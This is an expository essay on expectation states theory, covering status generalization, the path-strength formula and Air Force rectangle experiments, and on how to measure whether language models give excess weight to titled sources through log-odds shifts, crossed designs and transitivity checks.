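# Whether language models reproduce human status hierarchies when weighing conflicting claims

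## How status decides whom people believe

Status is the respect and presumed competence that people widely grant to a person, group or institution. A source is any person, institution, document or AI agent to which someone attributes a claim. When two sources disagree and a listener cannot check the answer, the listener tends to believe the one with higher status. Sociologists have measured this tendency in laboratory groups since the 1960s, and have found it even when the status has nothing to do with the question.

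Suppose a visitor to a harbour town asks when the last ferry leaves. A professor of medicine says nine o'clock, and a deckhand who works the evening crossing says ten. Once the visitor knows both their jobs, the deckhand is the better person to believe, since medical expertise doesn't include ferry times. But if the visitor hears the professor's title and learns little about the deckhand, the visitor may well believe the professor.

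A language model can be given two conflicting claims, one attributed to a professor and one with no title attached, in search results, company files or messages from other AI systems. We don't yet know whether the title moves the model's answer toward the professor's claim, how far it does so, or whether the effect resembles the pattern seen in people.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

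A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word in an enormous body of mostly human writing. In instruction tuning, they train it further on requests paired with suitable replies, so that it answers a question rather than continuing with more questions, as it might have before. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give responses human or AI raters prefer. The internal numbers usually stay fixed after that, and anything a user wants the model to take into account has to go into the prompt, the text that accompanies the request. A professor's title reaches the model as a few words in the prompt. The title is a status cue, which is any information that signals a source's standing.

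Because a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, researchers can measure shifts too small to change which answer it chooses. For example, a model might give "nine" and "ten" a probability of 0.5 each, then give "nine" 0.7 once the prompt mentions that the professor supports it. A convenient scale for such changes is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here, the professor's support raises the log-odds of "nine" from 0 to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

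Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence can be added together. With two possible answers, a source that picks the right one with probability *a* justifies a shift of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), so a deckhand who is right nine times in ten justifies a shift of 2.2. Excess weight is the log-odds by which the model favours a source beyond what the evidence of its accuracy justifies. A professor whose guess about ferries is no better than a coin toss justifies no shift, so the whole 0.85 would be excess weight.

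### Expectation states theory

Expectation states theory is the main sociological account of how status turns into influence. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971), a Stanford report that the *American Sociological Review* published the following year, began with a set of findings that nobody had connected. On the rounds of a psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident talked more than the most aggressive nurse. In juries, sex and occupation predicted who spoke, who became foreman and whom the others thought competent. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots influenced decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong, and even when the crew's task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture, which has little to do with flying.

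In what sociologists call status generalization, status from outside a task shapes how much influence people have within it, even when that status is irrelevant to the task. Berger and colleagues' theory covers people who share a task with a right and a wrong outcome, want to succeed at it, and think it both legitimate and necessary to use one another's opinions. A jury meets these conditions, but a dinner party usually doesn't. Berger and colleagues offered them as sufficient conditions and left open what happens when they aren't met.

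The theory distinguishes two kinds of attribute. A diffuse status characteristic, such as gender or occupational rank, has states that people value differently, and they expect someone with the more valued state to be smarter or more capable overall. A specific status characteristic is a defined ability, such as skill in arithmetic, and it affects expectations only for tasks that require it.

A characteristic becomes salient when it distinguishes the people present, as rank does between a captain and a sergeant. People then treat it as relevant to the task unless they already know that it isn't. Berger and colleagues call this the burden of proof and regard it as perhaps the strongest assumption in the theory. They give the example of a professor and a student about to play basketball. Both know that academic standing is unrelated to athletic ability, so neither infers from the professor's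 title who will play better. With an unfamiliar task, they would have no such knowledge and would treat the title as a sign of ability.

People next assume that someone of higher status also has greater ability. They therefore form performance expectations, which are predictions of how good one party's contributions will be compared with another's. These expectations determine who gets asked for an opinion, who volunteers one, whose opinion is praised and who gives way in a disagreement. The last of these is the one that matters for the ferry question. Deference here means changing an answer toward another source's claim.

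*Status Characteristics and Performance Expectations (2002)* argues that the burden of proof in this form conflicts with another of the theory's concepts, the generalized expectation state, and proposes a reformulation that makes competing predictions.

Later work also considered how deferring makes a person look. Ridgeway and Nakagawa (2017), in *Is Deference the Price of Being Seen as Reasonable?*, point to research in which people's behaviour depends most on what they think others expect of them. A low-ranking member may privately disagree and still defer, because resisting invites criticism and deferring earns a little respect. In one of their experiments, 188 American adults learned that they had scored 3 out of 10 on a test of the group's task, while two fictional teammates had scored 6 and 7. The participants then rated how the teammates would see them if they deferred and if they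 did not. Across three experiments and a nationally representative follow-up, low-status members expected to look reasonable for deferring, and higher-status members did see them that way. So people sometimes defer because they are persuaded and sometimes out of something closer to politeness, and a record of who changed an answer does not show which.

### From a title to a number

The 1971 theory ranked people but gave no quantities, and it handled only two people and one characteristic. Joseph Berger, M. Hamit Fisek, Robert Norman and Morris Zelditch removed both limits in a 1977 book. Balkwell (1990) sets out the book's arithmetic step by step in *Status Characteristics & Social Interaction*.

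In the arithmetic, each chain of reasoning from a person to success or failure is a path, measured by its number of links. "She has the ability this task needs, and that ability brings success" has two links. A companion path has three links: she has high ability, high ability is the opposite of low ability, and low ability brings failure. If the task has nothing to do with rank, a captain's rank leads to success through four links: he is a captain, captains are capable people in general, capable people will be good at this task, and being good at it brings success. The companion to that path has five links.

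Longer paths are weaker. If *f*(*i*) is the strength of a path with *i* links, the 1977 model makes one path worth as much as *k* paths that are one link longer, which gives

*f*(*i*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(4))^(*k*^(4 − *i*)).

*A Program for Calculating P(S) in Complex, Asymmetric Status Structures* (Walker, 1999) gives *f*(4) = .1768 and *k* = 3 as the usual values. With these values, the strengths for two, three, four, five and six links are .826, .442, .177, .063 and .021.

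To combine information, one first pools all the paths that favour a person, and separately all those that count against the same person:

*e*⁺ = 1 − (1 − *f*(*i*))(1 − *f*(*j*))…, over the favourable paths,

*e*⁻ = 1 − (1 − *f*(*i*))(1 − *f*(*j*))…, over the unfavourable ones.

The person's overall expectation is *e*⁺ − *e*⁻. Write *e*_p for the person whose behaviour is in question and *e*_o for the partner. The prediction is

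P(S) = *m* + *q*(*e*_p − *e*_o),

where P(S) is the chance that the person stays with an initial answer after learning that the partner disagrees. The number *m* is the rate of staying when neither has an advantage, and *q* measures how strongly expectations turn into influence. Researchers estimate both from data. Walker's demonstration uses *m* = .66 and *q* = .1.

In the first case, the captain and his junior partner differ on an irrelevant diffuse characteristic. The captain has two paths in his favour, one of four links and one of five, so *e*_p = 1 − (1 − .177)(1 − .063) = .228. His junior partner has the same two paths with the opposite sign, so *e*_o = −.228. The captain's advantage is therefore .457, and his P(S) is .66 + .1 × .457 = .706. The same formula gives the junior partner a P(S) of .614.

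Now take a relevant specific ability. The paths have two and three links, so *e*_p = 1 − (1 − .826)(1 − .442) = .903. The advantage is 1.806, the abler partner keeps an answer with probability .841, and the less able one with probability .479. The same method covers people who differ in both respects:

| The person, compared with the partner | Expectation advantage | P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rank, ability unknown | +0.457 | .706 |
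| Lower rank, ability unknown | −0.457 | .614 |
| Better at the task, equal rank | +1.806 | .841 |
| Better at the task, higher rank | +1.851 | .845 |
| Better at the task, lower rank | +1.349 | .795 |
| Worse at the task, equal rank | −1.806 | .479 |
| Worse at the task, higher rank | −1.349 | .525 |

In these figures, the relevant ability gives about four times the advantage of the irrelevant rank. This ratio bears on any test of a language model, and it depends little on the exact path strengths. It lies between 4.1 and 4.6 with two rival sets of strengths, one from Balkwell and one based on an exponential formula that Walker also includes.

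Rank moves the result by 4.6 percentage points here when it contradicts ability, but adds less than half a point when it agrees, because the second favourable signal mostly repeats the first. An experiment that always gives the better-informed source the better title will therefore find hardly any effect of titles, even among people who are quite susceptible to them.

The basic formula rates people as either high or low on each characteristic, which is crude for academic ranks such as lecturer, reader and professor. *Graded Status Characteristics and Expectation States (2011)* adds a weighting function to extend the formula to characteristics with more than two levels.

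### The rectangle experiment

Berger and colleagues tested their assumptions on 180 staff sergeants of the US Air Force. Each sergeant sat alone at a console, saw a series of large rectangles made up of smaller black and white ones, and decided whether black or white covered more area. The experimenters had chosen patterns so ambiguous that people split about evenly, but they told the sergeants that every pattern had a correct answer. They also said that success depended on "contrast sensitivity", an ability unrelated to artistic or mathematical talent, so the sergeants probably had no prior beliefs about who would be good at it.

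On each trial the sergeant made a first choice, saw what looked like the partner's choice, and then made a final one. A control machine generated the supposed partner's choices, so the experimenters decided when the two disagreed. They stressed to the sergeants that only the final choice counted and that taking advice was legitimate. Some sergeants believed their partner was an airman third class, well below them, and others believed he was a captain. The supposed partner always came from a distant unit, so there was no direct line of command.

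The experimenters also varied how much they told the sergeants. Some heard only the partner's rank. Others also heard that the partner had scored above or below them on a general army classification test, always in line with his rank. A last group heard all this and that people with high scores judged contrast better. The table gives the share of disagreements in which the sergeants kept their first answer.

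| What the sergeant knew | Partner an airman | Partner a captain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | .81 | .75 | 6 points |
| Rank and test score | .82 | .74 | 8 points |
| Rank, test score, and that the score predicts success | .88 | .74 | 14 points |

This gap, the deference asymmetry, is the lower-status party's rate of deference minus the higher-status party's. It is in the direction the theory predicts. Rank alone was enough to produce it, even though rank had no bearing on the rectangle task and nobody had suggested that it did.

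The rank-only comparison in the first row is the purest test of status generalization, but its result is the weakest. Based on the standard deviations that Berger and colleagues report, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, below the two or so that researchers usually require. The other differences are 2.7 and 4.1 standard errors. In interviews afterwards, some sergeants doubted that they differed much in ability from younger enlisted men, and Berger and colleagues suggest that the test scores removed this doubt. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that rank alone produced only part of the effect.

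No sergeant had a partner of equal rank either, so the data cannot show whether higher rank made men stubborn or lower rank made them yield. The rectangle task had no correct answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error, and we cannot say that the sergeants who yielded to captains were wrong.

### Later tests and failures

James Moore had run an education version a few years earlier, with 85 students from a junior college. He told 45 of them that their partner came from a nearby high school and 40 that the partner came from Stanford. Berger and colleagues report that the students told Stanford changed their answers more often. About half of each group had also heard that students from the better school did better at the task, but this made no significant difference. That fits the burden of proof, under which people should connect education with ability at the task without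 being prompted. With about twenty students in each condition, though, Moore could easily have missed a real difference.

Age works in a similar way. In experiments by Larry Hembroff, Michael Martin and Jane Sell, female students met a partner over a television link, either an eleven-year-old girl or a woman of thirty-eight. In Balkwell's tabulation, the students kept their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with the girl and 60 per cent with the woman. When Murray Webster gave people feedback on their ability at the task, those who were told they had done better than their partner kept 73 to 78 per cent of their answers, and those who were told they had done worse kept 41 to 44 per cent. The gap was more than thirty points for task ability, compared with eight for age and six for rank. The samples and procedures differed, but the relative sizes of these gaps are roughly what one would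 expect from the formula.

Researchers disagreed for longer about what happens when status and ability conflict. Lee Freese and Bernard Cohen argued in 1973 that people "balance" the picture by ignoring whatever does not fit, so someone who had seen good evidence of a partner's competence would disregard the partner's low rank altogether. Berger's side held that people combine everything they know, so the low rank always has some effect. Given enough evidence of the deckhand's knowledge, people would therefore ignore the professor's title under balancing but still give it some weight under combining.

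Balkwell's reanalysis favours the combining model. In an experiment by Webster and James Driskell, people who had done worse than their partner on two tests kept their answers 51 per cent of the time, while people who had done just as badly but had higher diffuse status than their partner kept theirs 58 per cent of the time. The combining model fits these data well, but the balancing model can be rejected at the 5 per cent level.

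Freese and Cohen's data fit both models only after Balkwell swapped two pairs of results that he believes the original article printed the wrong way round. As printed, the figures contradict both Freese and Cohen's theory and Balkwell's, and a near-replication of the status conditions produced a figure close to the swapped one. These are decent reasons, but the correction is still a reader's. Balkwell also says that almost all the critical studies came from researchers in Freese and Cohen's line and almost all the supportive ones from researchers in Berger's. He thanks Berger for comments on his own drafts.

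Some results did not match the predictions. In her 1968 dissertation, Marjorie Seashore paired white women from a junior college with supposed partners who differed in race, in college, or in both, and found no differences between conditions. Cohen, Joan Kiker and Ron Kruse suspected that the participants had also learned what they had in common with the partner, such as age and sex, and that this had weakened the effect of the differences. Their replication supported this explanation, but Balkwell reads later experiments as evidence against it. Martin and Sell emphasised to some participants that the partner was the same age, sex and university class, and the gap between high- and low-ability participants changed by only about one percentage point. If shared traits matter so little, Seashore's null result has no agreed explanation. Berger and colleagues concede that her procedure differed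 from theirs in several ways, any of which might be responsible.

The combining model also failed to fit the full set of fifteen conditions from Hembroff, Martin and Sell. Balkwell made it fit eight of them by assuming that participants stopped believing their test results when the scores contradicted each other too much. He offers this assumption as a conjecture, which he made after the data were collected.

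The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies. Kalkhoff and Thye (2006) carried out the first formal one in *Expectation States Theory and Research* and found that reported effects varied in size, sometimes widely. In *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, Thye and Kalkhoff (2009) then listed estimates of *m* and *q* for 28 experiments. Every estimate of *q* is positive, which is impressive consistency for more than thirty years of research. However, the list omits the null result in Seashore's unpublished dissertation and may omit others.

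The estimates range from .005 to .220, with a median of .095. With the median and the path strengths above, the formula gives a gap of about nine percentage points for an irrelevant diffuse characteristic. The gap is half a point at the lowest estimate and twenty points at the highest.

Much of this spread comes from differences in procedure. Compared with Berger's original setting, introducing partners by video raised *q* by .041, and a computerised version that Martha Foschi and colleagues developed lowered it by .054. Thye and Kalkhoff still found significant variation they could not explain after allowing for the setting, the number of trials, the sample size and the share of participants excluded.

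Foschi's 1996 experiment on men and women yields a *q* of .044, and a 2002 experiment on gender by Foschi and Vanessa Lapointe yields .005, the two lowest values on the list. Both used the computerised setting, which lowers *q* for other characteristics as well, so the low values could result from the procedure or could mean that gender had become a weak status characteristic among the students tested. Jury studies from the 1950s, which used live discussion, found strong differences by sex.

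The baseline *m* also varies, from .50 to .79 across the 28 experiments. In a separate study by J. David Knottnerus and Theodore Greenstein, the pressure to conform was so strong that people kept their own answers only about a quarter of the time. Status still made a difference, as they kept 32 per cent of their answers against a lower-status partner and 20 per cent against a higher-status one. How readily people yield is therefore a separate quantity from how much status affects their yielding. A language model that yields to nearly everyone may have a large status gap, a small one or none.

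### What it would mean for a model to reproduce this

At its weakest, the claim that a language model reproduces human status hierarchies could mean that it ranks people in the same order as humans do, deferring more to a captain than to an airman and more to a professor than to a deckhand. This is the easiest sense to test, and *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) has adapted Berger's design to pairs of models to test it. A model can pass such a test and still give rank far more or far less weight than people do.

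In a stricter sense, a model reproduces the human hierarchy only if it gives ability and status the same relative weights as people do. Among people, a relevant ability should count roughly four times as much as an irrelevant status difference, and a title should matter most when it contradicts ability. A model that believed the professor over a deckhand with a long record of correct sailing times would share the human ordering but fail this test. A model that ignored titles as soon as it had any evidence of competence would also fail, because people apparently still give titles some weight.

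In the most demanding sense, a model reproduces a human status hierarchy only if the same process produces the result. One consequence of the burden of proof can be tested directly. A title should influence the answer when the prompt doesn't mention whether the title is relevant, but not when the prompt states that it has no bearing on the task. A model could behave this way because its training text contains the same pattern, without forming anything like an expectation about its partner. Other parts of the human process may have no counterpart in a model. Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980), in *Status Organizing Processes*, define their subject as inequality in face-to-face interaction. Some people in these experiments yielded in order to look reasonable to their teammates, but a model that reads two claims and answers once has no teammates and so cannot yield for that reason.

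## How to measure whether a model ranks sources by status

Siding with the source who has the better title is often sensible, so counting how often a model does this does not show that it ranks sources by status. If a cardiologist and a neighbour disagree about a chest pain, the patient should believe the cardiologist, because hardly anyone becomes a cardiologist without learning a good deal about hearts. The title is evidence about who is right in that dispute, but it would be very weak evidence, if any, in a dispute about ferries.

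A test has to separate the information a title gives about accuracy from any extra weight the model gives the title. This is difficult because nobody knows exactly how informative a title is. Professors of medicine might remember timetables slightly better than other people do, in which case a model would be right to trust them slightly more. A test can avoid this problem by asking about something on which the title cannot help, such as the birthday of a person who doesn't exist. It can also tell the model how often each source has been right. The title then adds little information, and we can calculate how much weight each claim deserves.

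In Barkett's adaptation of the rectangle experiment, each model learned its partner's credentials in sentiment analysis and rated the sentiment of film reviews. Barkett chose relevant credentials to test a stronger form of the theory. But a model that defers to an expert in the task may simply be using good information, so this design can reveal a ranking of partners without showing that the ranking is a bias.

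### Three measures

The deference asymmetry suits experiments in which two parties answer, see each other's answers and may then revise:

deference asymmetry = P(lower-status party defers) − P(higher-status party defers).

If both parties defer in 75 per cent of trials, the asymmetry is zero. Barkett's models gave ratings between 0 and 1, and any move of more than 0.01 toward the partner's rating counted as deference. This loses information about the size of the move, because a move from 0.40 to 0.42 counts as much as one from 0.40 to 0.90.

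Often there is no partner, only a model reading two documents that disagree. For this case Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, devised a source preference score. Their models read two tables about an invented person or thing, identical except for one detail such as a date of birth, and chose between the two versions. The models did this once with no sources named and once with a source above each table. The score is

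SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

averaged over many pairs of tables. If naming the sources raises the probability of version A from 0.55 to 0.70, the score is 0.15 in favour of A's source over B's. Whatever inclined the model toward A beforehand drops out.

The log-odds shift makes the same comparison on a different scale. If *p*₀ is the probability of an answer before a source supports it and *p*₁ the probability afterwards, then

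Δ = ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)).

When a researcher compares sources across questions of different difficulty, it matters whether their effects are measured in probability or log-odds. A rise from 0.50 to 0.70 and a rise from 0.75 to 0.95 both add 0.20 to the probability, but the log-odds shifts are 0.85 and 1.85. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, give a good reason to prefer log-odds. They added a line to multiple-choice questions stating that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. In three small reasoning models, the average log-odds shift was about the same whether the answer started at a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. On the probability scale, the same source would have looked strong on some questions and weak on others, because a log-odds shift of 2 takes an answer from 0.50 to 0.88 but from 0.90 only to 0.985.

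Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues estimated probabilities by running each question up to 500 times and counting answers. To avoid infinities, they added half an answer to each side of the count, so if *k* of *n* runs give the answer, the log-odds are ln((*k* + ½)/(*n* − *k* + ½)). This correction limits how large an effect the experiment can detect. With 500 runs, the log-odds cannot exceed 6.9, so if the model already gave an answer 495 times, a source can raise that answer's log-odds by at most 2.4.

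Models are also more open to suggestion on some questions than on others, whoever makes the suggestion. Across questions, the shifts produced by the friend and by the dog correlated at 0.78 to 0.89. Guo and colleagues therefore split each shift into a part that depends on the source and a part that depends on the question and the suggested answer. This split is useful for studying status because the professor's raw shift includes the model's willingness to follow anyone. Even the dog moved two of the models by 2 or more on average. Subtracting the dog's shift from the professor's on the same question leaves roughly what the word "professor" adds.

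### How large a shift a source deserves

Suppose a question has four options and a source picks the correct one with probability *r*. When the source is wrong, it picks each of the three wrong options equally often, so each has probability (1 − *r*)/3. Now the source names option X. If X is correct, the probability that the source would name it was *r*. If some other option is correct, the probability that the source would name X was (1 − *r*)/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on X by the ratio of these two numbers, and the logarithm of that ratio is the justified shift:

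Δ = ln(3*r*/(1 − *r*)).

A source that is right 25 per cent of the time does no better than a random guess, so the ratio is 1 and the justified shift is zero. At 70 per cent the shift is ln 7, or 1.95, and at 95 per cent it is 4.04. At 5 per cent it is −1.85, because a source that does worse than chance gives a reason to doubt the option it names. With *K* options, *K* − 1 replaces the 3, and with two options the formula becomes ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), as in the ferry example.

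Guo and colleagues use this formula as their benchmark. It assumes that the model treats the stated accuracy as correct and starts from the probabilities it assigned without the source. It also assumes that a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the wrong options, which is often false for real questions. If nearly everyone who errs chooses the same tempting wrong option, a source that gives that option provides weaker evidence than the formula implies. Questions about invented facts, such as a made-up birthday, help with this problem because no wrong answer is more tempting than another.

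Excess weight is then the observed log-odds shift minus the justified one.

### A professor and a technician

Suppose a professor and a technician disagree on a yes/no question. The professor has been right on 60 per cent of similar questions and the technician on 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, and nothing else favours either answer.

If a professor answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 0.6, a technician does so with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent, then the professor is right and the technician wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The reverse has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. When they disagree, the professor is therefore right with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 0.27, which in log-odds is ln(0.12/0.32) = −0.98. The model's excess weight for the professor is its own log-odds minus this value. A model that gives the professor's claim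 a probability of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so its excess is 0.98. A model that gives the claim 0.40 correctly favors the technician but still has an excess of 0.58.

The professor's chance of being right when the two disagree has an upper limit even if their errors are not independent. Let *x* be the share of questions on which only the professor is right. The technician is right 20 points more often overall, so the share on which only the technician is right is *x* + 0.2. When they disagree, the professor's chance of being right is therefore *x*/(2*x* + 0.2). The technician errs on just 20 per cent of questions, so *x* cannot exceed 0.2 and the professor's chance cannot exceed one third. This means 0.50 is too high, and the excess weight is at least 0.69.

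The records have to be long. If the professor had been right three times out of five and the technician four times out of five, they would differ by a single answer, and a reader who had found professors more accurate in general could reasonably favour the professor. When the records are 600 and 800 correct answers out of a thousand, that reader has almost no reasonable grounds for doing so.

A model might also answer 0.50 because it ignores both titles and records. Swapping the records, so that the professor has the 80 per cent record and the technician has the 60 per cent one, distinguishes these cases. The table shows the probability that each of four hypothetical models assigns to the professor's claim.

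| What the model uses | Professor 60%, technician 80% | Professor 80%, technician 60% | Weight of title | Weight of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | .27 | .73 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Neither | .50 | .50 | 0 | 0 |
| Title only | .73 | .73 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Records and title | .50 | .88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last two columns are calculated from the log-odds of the two probabilities. Half the sum of the log-odds is the weight of the title, and half their difference is the weight of the records, which should be 0.98. If we tested only the first arrangement, the second and fourth models would look identical, though only one has a status bias.

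### Choices and probabilities

In this example 0.50 stands for how likely the professor is to be right. Most experiments instead record which answer the model chooses, and the two can differ a great deal. A reader who wants as many correct answers as possible will always choose the technician and never the professor, even though the professor has a 0.27 chance of being right. A model that chose the professor in 27 per cent of runs might look well calibrated, but it would be right in only about 60 per cent of disagreements, compared with 73 per cent for that reader.

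Looking only at choices can also miss a bias. If the model that gives the professor a probability of 0.40 picks the likelier answer, it will choose the technician every time and appear to give the professor no excess weight. The bias shows up in choices only when it raises the professor's probability above 0.50.

Both studies above measure something closer to a choice rate than to the probability a model would state if asked how likely a claim is to be true. Schuster and colleagues record the probability that a model's next piece of text will be one option letter or the other, with no reasoning beforehand. Guo and colleagues let the model reason and count its final answers over repeated runs. Part of any gap between such data and the Bayesian benchmark could therefore come from the way a model turns a probability into a choice. The direction of a shift is less open to this problem, because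 support from a source no better than chance should change neither the probability of an answer nor the rate at which a model chooses it. A consistent rise in either suggests that the model gives that source too much weight.

Choice rates are the better measure for comparing models with people, because Berger and colleagues' human results come from recording whether sergeants kept or changed their answers.

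### A crossed design

To find out what moves a model, a researcher has to vary several features of the sources independently. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, did this with a source's past accuracy, the quality of its current evidence and whether two reports came from independent observations. Each feature took two values, which made eight combinations for each scenario. In a companion test, two sources backed rival answers A and B, and only their past records changed places:

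history effect = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record).

A value of zero means the exchange made no difference, and a value of one means every choice followed the better record. The same subtraction works for titles.

A test of status would vary three features of the sources independently, namely an irrelevant title, a relevant ability and a track record. Suppose a professor of medicine and a deckhand disagree about when the last ferry leaves. Either may be the one trained to read the harbour's timetables, and either may have given more correct sailing times in the past. The wording of the two claims stays fixed, and each claim appears equally often with each source. Each feature can favour one source, favour the other or be missing from the prompt, which makes 27 combinations.

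The path arithmetic of expectation states theory gives a prediction for each. As before, an irrelevant title has paths of four and five links to success or failure, and the relevant ability has paths of two and three. A track record can reasonably be read as a path of three links, with a companion path of four: the source has been right before, people who have been right before have the ability, and the ability brings success. If the record is treated as the ability itself, the paths have two and three links, and the record counts as much as the training. The expectation advantages below use the first reading, and a positive number means that the theory favours the source in question over its rival.

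| Ability | Track record | Higher title | Lower title | Title declared irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | +1.931 | +1.454 | +1.911 |
| Better | Worse | +0.769 | +0.515 | +0.725 |
| Worse | Better | −0.515 | −0.769 | −0.725 |
| Worse | Worse | −1.454 | −1.931 | −1.911 |
| Not stated | Not stated | +0.457 | −0.457 | 0 |

The title never reverses the order that ability and record produce, but its influence varies from row to row. Moving from the lower title to the higher one adds 0.914 when nothing else is known, 0.477 when ability and record agree, and only 0.254 when they conflict. The effect shrinks because each further path on the same side adds less than the one before. When ability and record conflict, both sides already contain strong paths, so the title makes little difference whichever side it joins.

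A model that treated the title as independent evidence would add the same log-odds in every row. A fixed log-odds shift changes probabilities most near 0.50, which is where the rows with conflicting ability and record are likely to fall. So the title should matter most in those rows if it works as ordinary evidence, whereas expectation states theory predicts that it matters least there. Under Freese and Cohen's balancing model, a lower title should have no effect on a source with both the better ability and the better record.

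Some human evidence supports intermediate values in the mixed rows. In the experiments in *Consistent and inconsistent social characteristics and the determination of power and prestige* (1970), Joseph Berger and Hamit Fisek assigned people high or low standing on two equally relevant abilities. People who were high on one and low on the other resisted influence less than people high on both, and more than people low on both.

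If the prompt states that the title has no bearing on the task, the theory predicts that the source's advantage will depend only on ability and record, as the last column of the table shows. A laboratory study by Julie Stulac, which Berger and colleagues describe in their 1980 review, suggests that such statements work on people. Stulac told children that reading skill was unrelated to the abilities a new task required. On a later task, the children with a reputation as good readers dominated their groups far less than in groups that had not heard this. Stulac also told them that someone good at one of the new abilities was unlikely to be good at the others, so the statement about reading may not explain the whole effect.

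Ferry times are a risky topic for this part of the test because most people already know that medicine has nothing to do with sailing times. If a model has learned the same from its training, the theory predicts that the title will have no effect even without a declaration, and the last three columns should match. Berger's team avoided this problem by making up a skill, "contrast sensitivity", and a test of models needs an equally unfamiliar one. The test should also include a version of the prompt that replaces the declaration with another sentence of the same length, because any extra sentence might change the answer.

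The theory describes a person working with a partner, but the model here is an outsider comparing two strangers. It is therefore fair to test the order of the cells and the relative sizes of the effects. The percentages from the rectangle experiment do not apply, because the model has no first answer to keep.

### Controls

Models often favour the first or the second option regardless of its content. If the professor's claim always came first, a model that favours the first option would appear to prefer professors. Schuster and colleagues presented every pair of tables in both orders and averaged the results, which removes this false preference. But a model that nearly always chooses the same position can show little response to anything else. Across their 13 models, stronger position preferences went with weaker source preferences (a rank correlation of −0.4), so the averaged scores probably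 understate how much sources matter.

A model may also prefer the letter A to the letter B, regardless of its position. Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with the numerals 1 and 2 instead, and 12 of the 13 models ranked the types of source in the same order. When the researchers reworded the instruction, 10 models kept the same ranking.

Real sources and facts can distort the measurement, because a model may have read thousands of opinions about a particular newspaper or may already know the fact in dispute. Schuster and colleagues therefore built 7,440 conflicts about invented people, buildings, events and products, and attributed the claims to invented newspapers, agencies, individuals and social media accounts. In checks of these materials, the models identified the type of a made-up source, such as the "Hearthview District Daily Sun", at least 98 per cent of the time. When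 no source was named, they chose the altered details about as often as the original ones.

An invented status cue can affect a model's choice for reasons other than status. When the experimenters attached circulation figures to newspapers, a model might have responded to any large number. To check this, they replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. Titles such as "Professor" need a similar check because they also make a name longer and more formal. Replacing the title with a neutral label of similar length would show whether that matters.

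A forced choice may also produce a preference that exists only because the prompt demanded an answer. When two unknown sources disagree about an invented birthday, the sensible reply is that nobody can tell. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and ran all six arrangements of tables and options. With sources named, the average probability of abstaining ranged from 0.2 per cent in two models to 56 per cent in another. The ranking of sources was the same as under forced choice for 11 of the 13 models, so the preferences do not depend on forcing the model to answer. However, once abstention is possible, the probabilities of the two answers no longer add up to one, so researchers have to analyse each separately.

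Asking a model which source is more credible is far easier than testing it on conflicting claims, but the two methods often give different results. Schuster and colleagues compared them in 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the preference in the model's choices but was stronger, and in 38 it had the opposite direction. The models also agreed with one another more when asked directly, so stated ratings would make their behaviour look more uniform than it is. Zhang and colleagues asked models in one conversation which source had the better record and asked for their choice in a separate one, so that the first reply could not influence the second. Among models that identified the better source almost perfectly, the effect of swapping the records ranged from no change in their choices to a complete reversal.

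Berger's rectangle experiment has been in journals and textbooks since 1972, so a model's training data probably includes descriptions of it. A prompt with a sergeant, a captain and some ambiguous rectangles might therefore lead the model to repeat the published result, in which the sergeant yields. Researchers can reduce this risk by using new tasks and new titles, and can ask the model in a separate conversation whether it can identify the study behind the prompt. It also helps to test predictions that few summaries mention, such as the prediction that a title matters least when ability and record conflict. A model is less likely to have memorised these than the standard textbook finding that lower-ranking people yield.

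### From pairs to a ranking

A model's pairwise preferences form a hierarchy only if they are transitive, meaning that they contain no cycles. There would be a cycle if a model favoured a professor over an engineer, an engineer over a nurse, and a nurse over a professor. To check for cycles, a researcher tests every pair of sources.

A transitive result is stronger evidence when the test includes more sources. Four sources make six pairs, and 24 of the 64 possible patterns of preference are transitive, so a model that chose at random within each pair would pass 37.5 per cent of the time. All 13 of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested were transitive over four types of source, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the models were independent. But the models come from only four families, so they are not independent. With seven sources there are 21 pairs, and the chance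 of passing at random falls to about a quarter of one per cent. Adding sources is the easiest way to make the test more demanding.

Small preferences may be noise, so a cycle made of them means little. Researchers usually address this with the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the questions with replacement and recalculating every preference. If a cycle appears in most of the samples, it is probably real. Schuster and colleagues used 10,000 samples, together with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

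Measuring preferences in log-odds allows a stricter test. If each source has a single weight, the preference for the professor over the nurse should equal the preference for the professor over the engineer plus the preference for the engineer over the nurse. If the last two are 0.4 and 0.6, the first should be close to 1.0. A model's preferences can be transitive and still fail this test, which means they fit a ranking but not a single numerical scale of status.

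Kendall's tau measures how closely a model's ranking of sources matches a human one. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If people rank four sources as professor, engineer, nurse and deckhand, and a model swaps only the first two, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 0.67. A high tau on a short list is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four sources match perfectly one time in 24.

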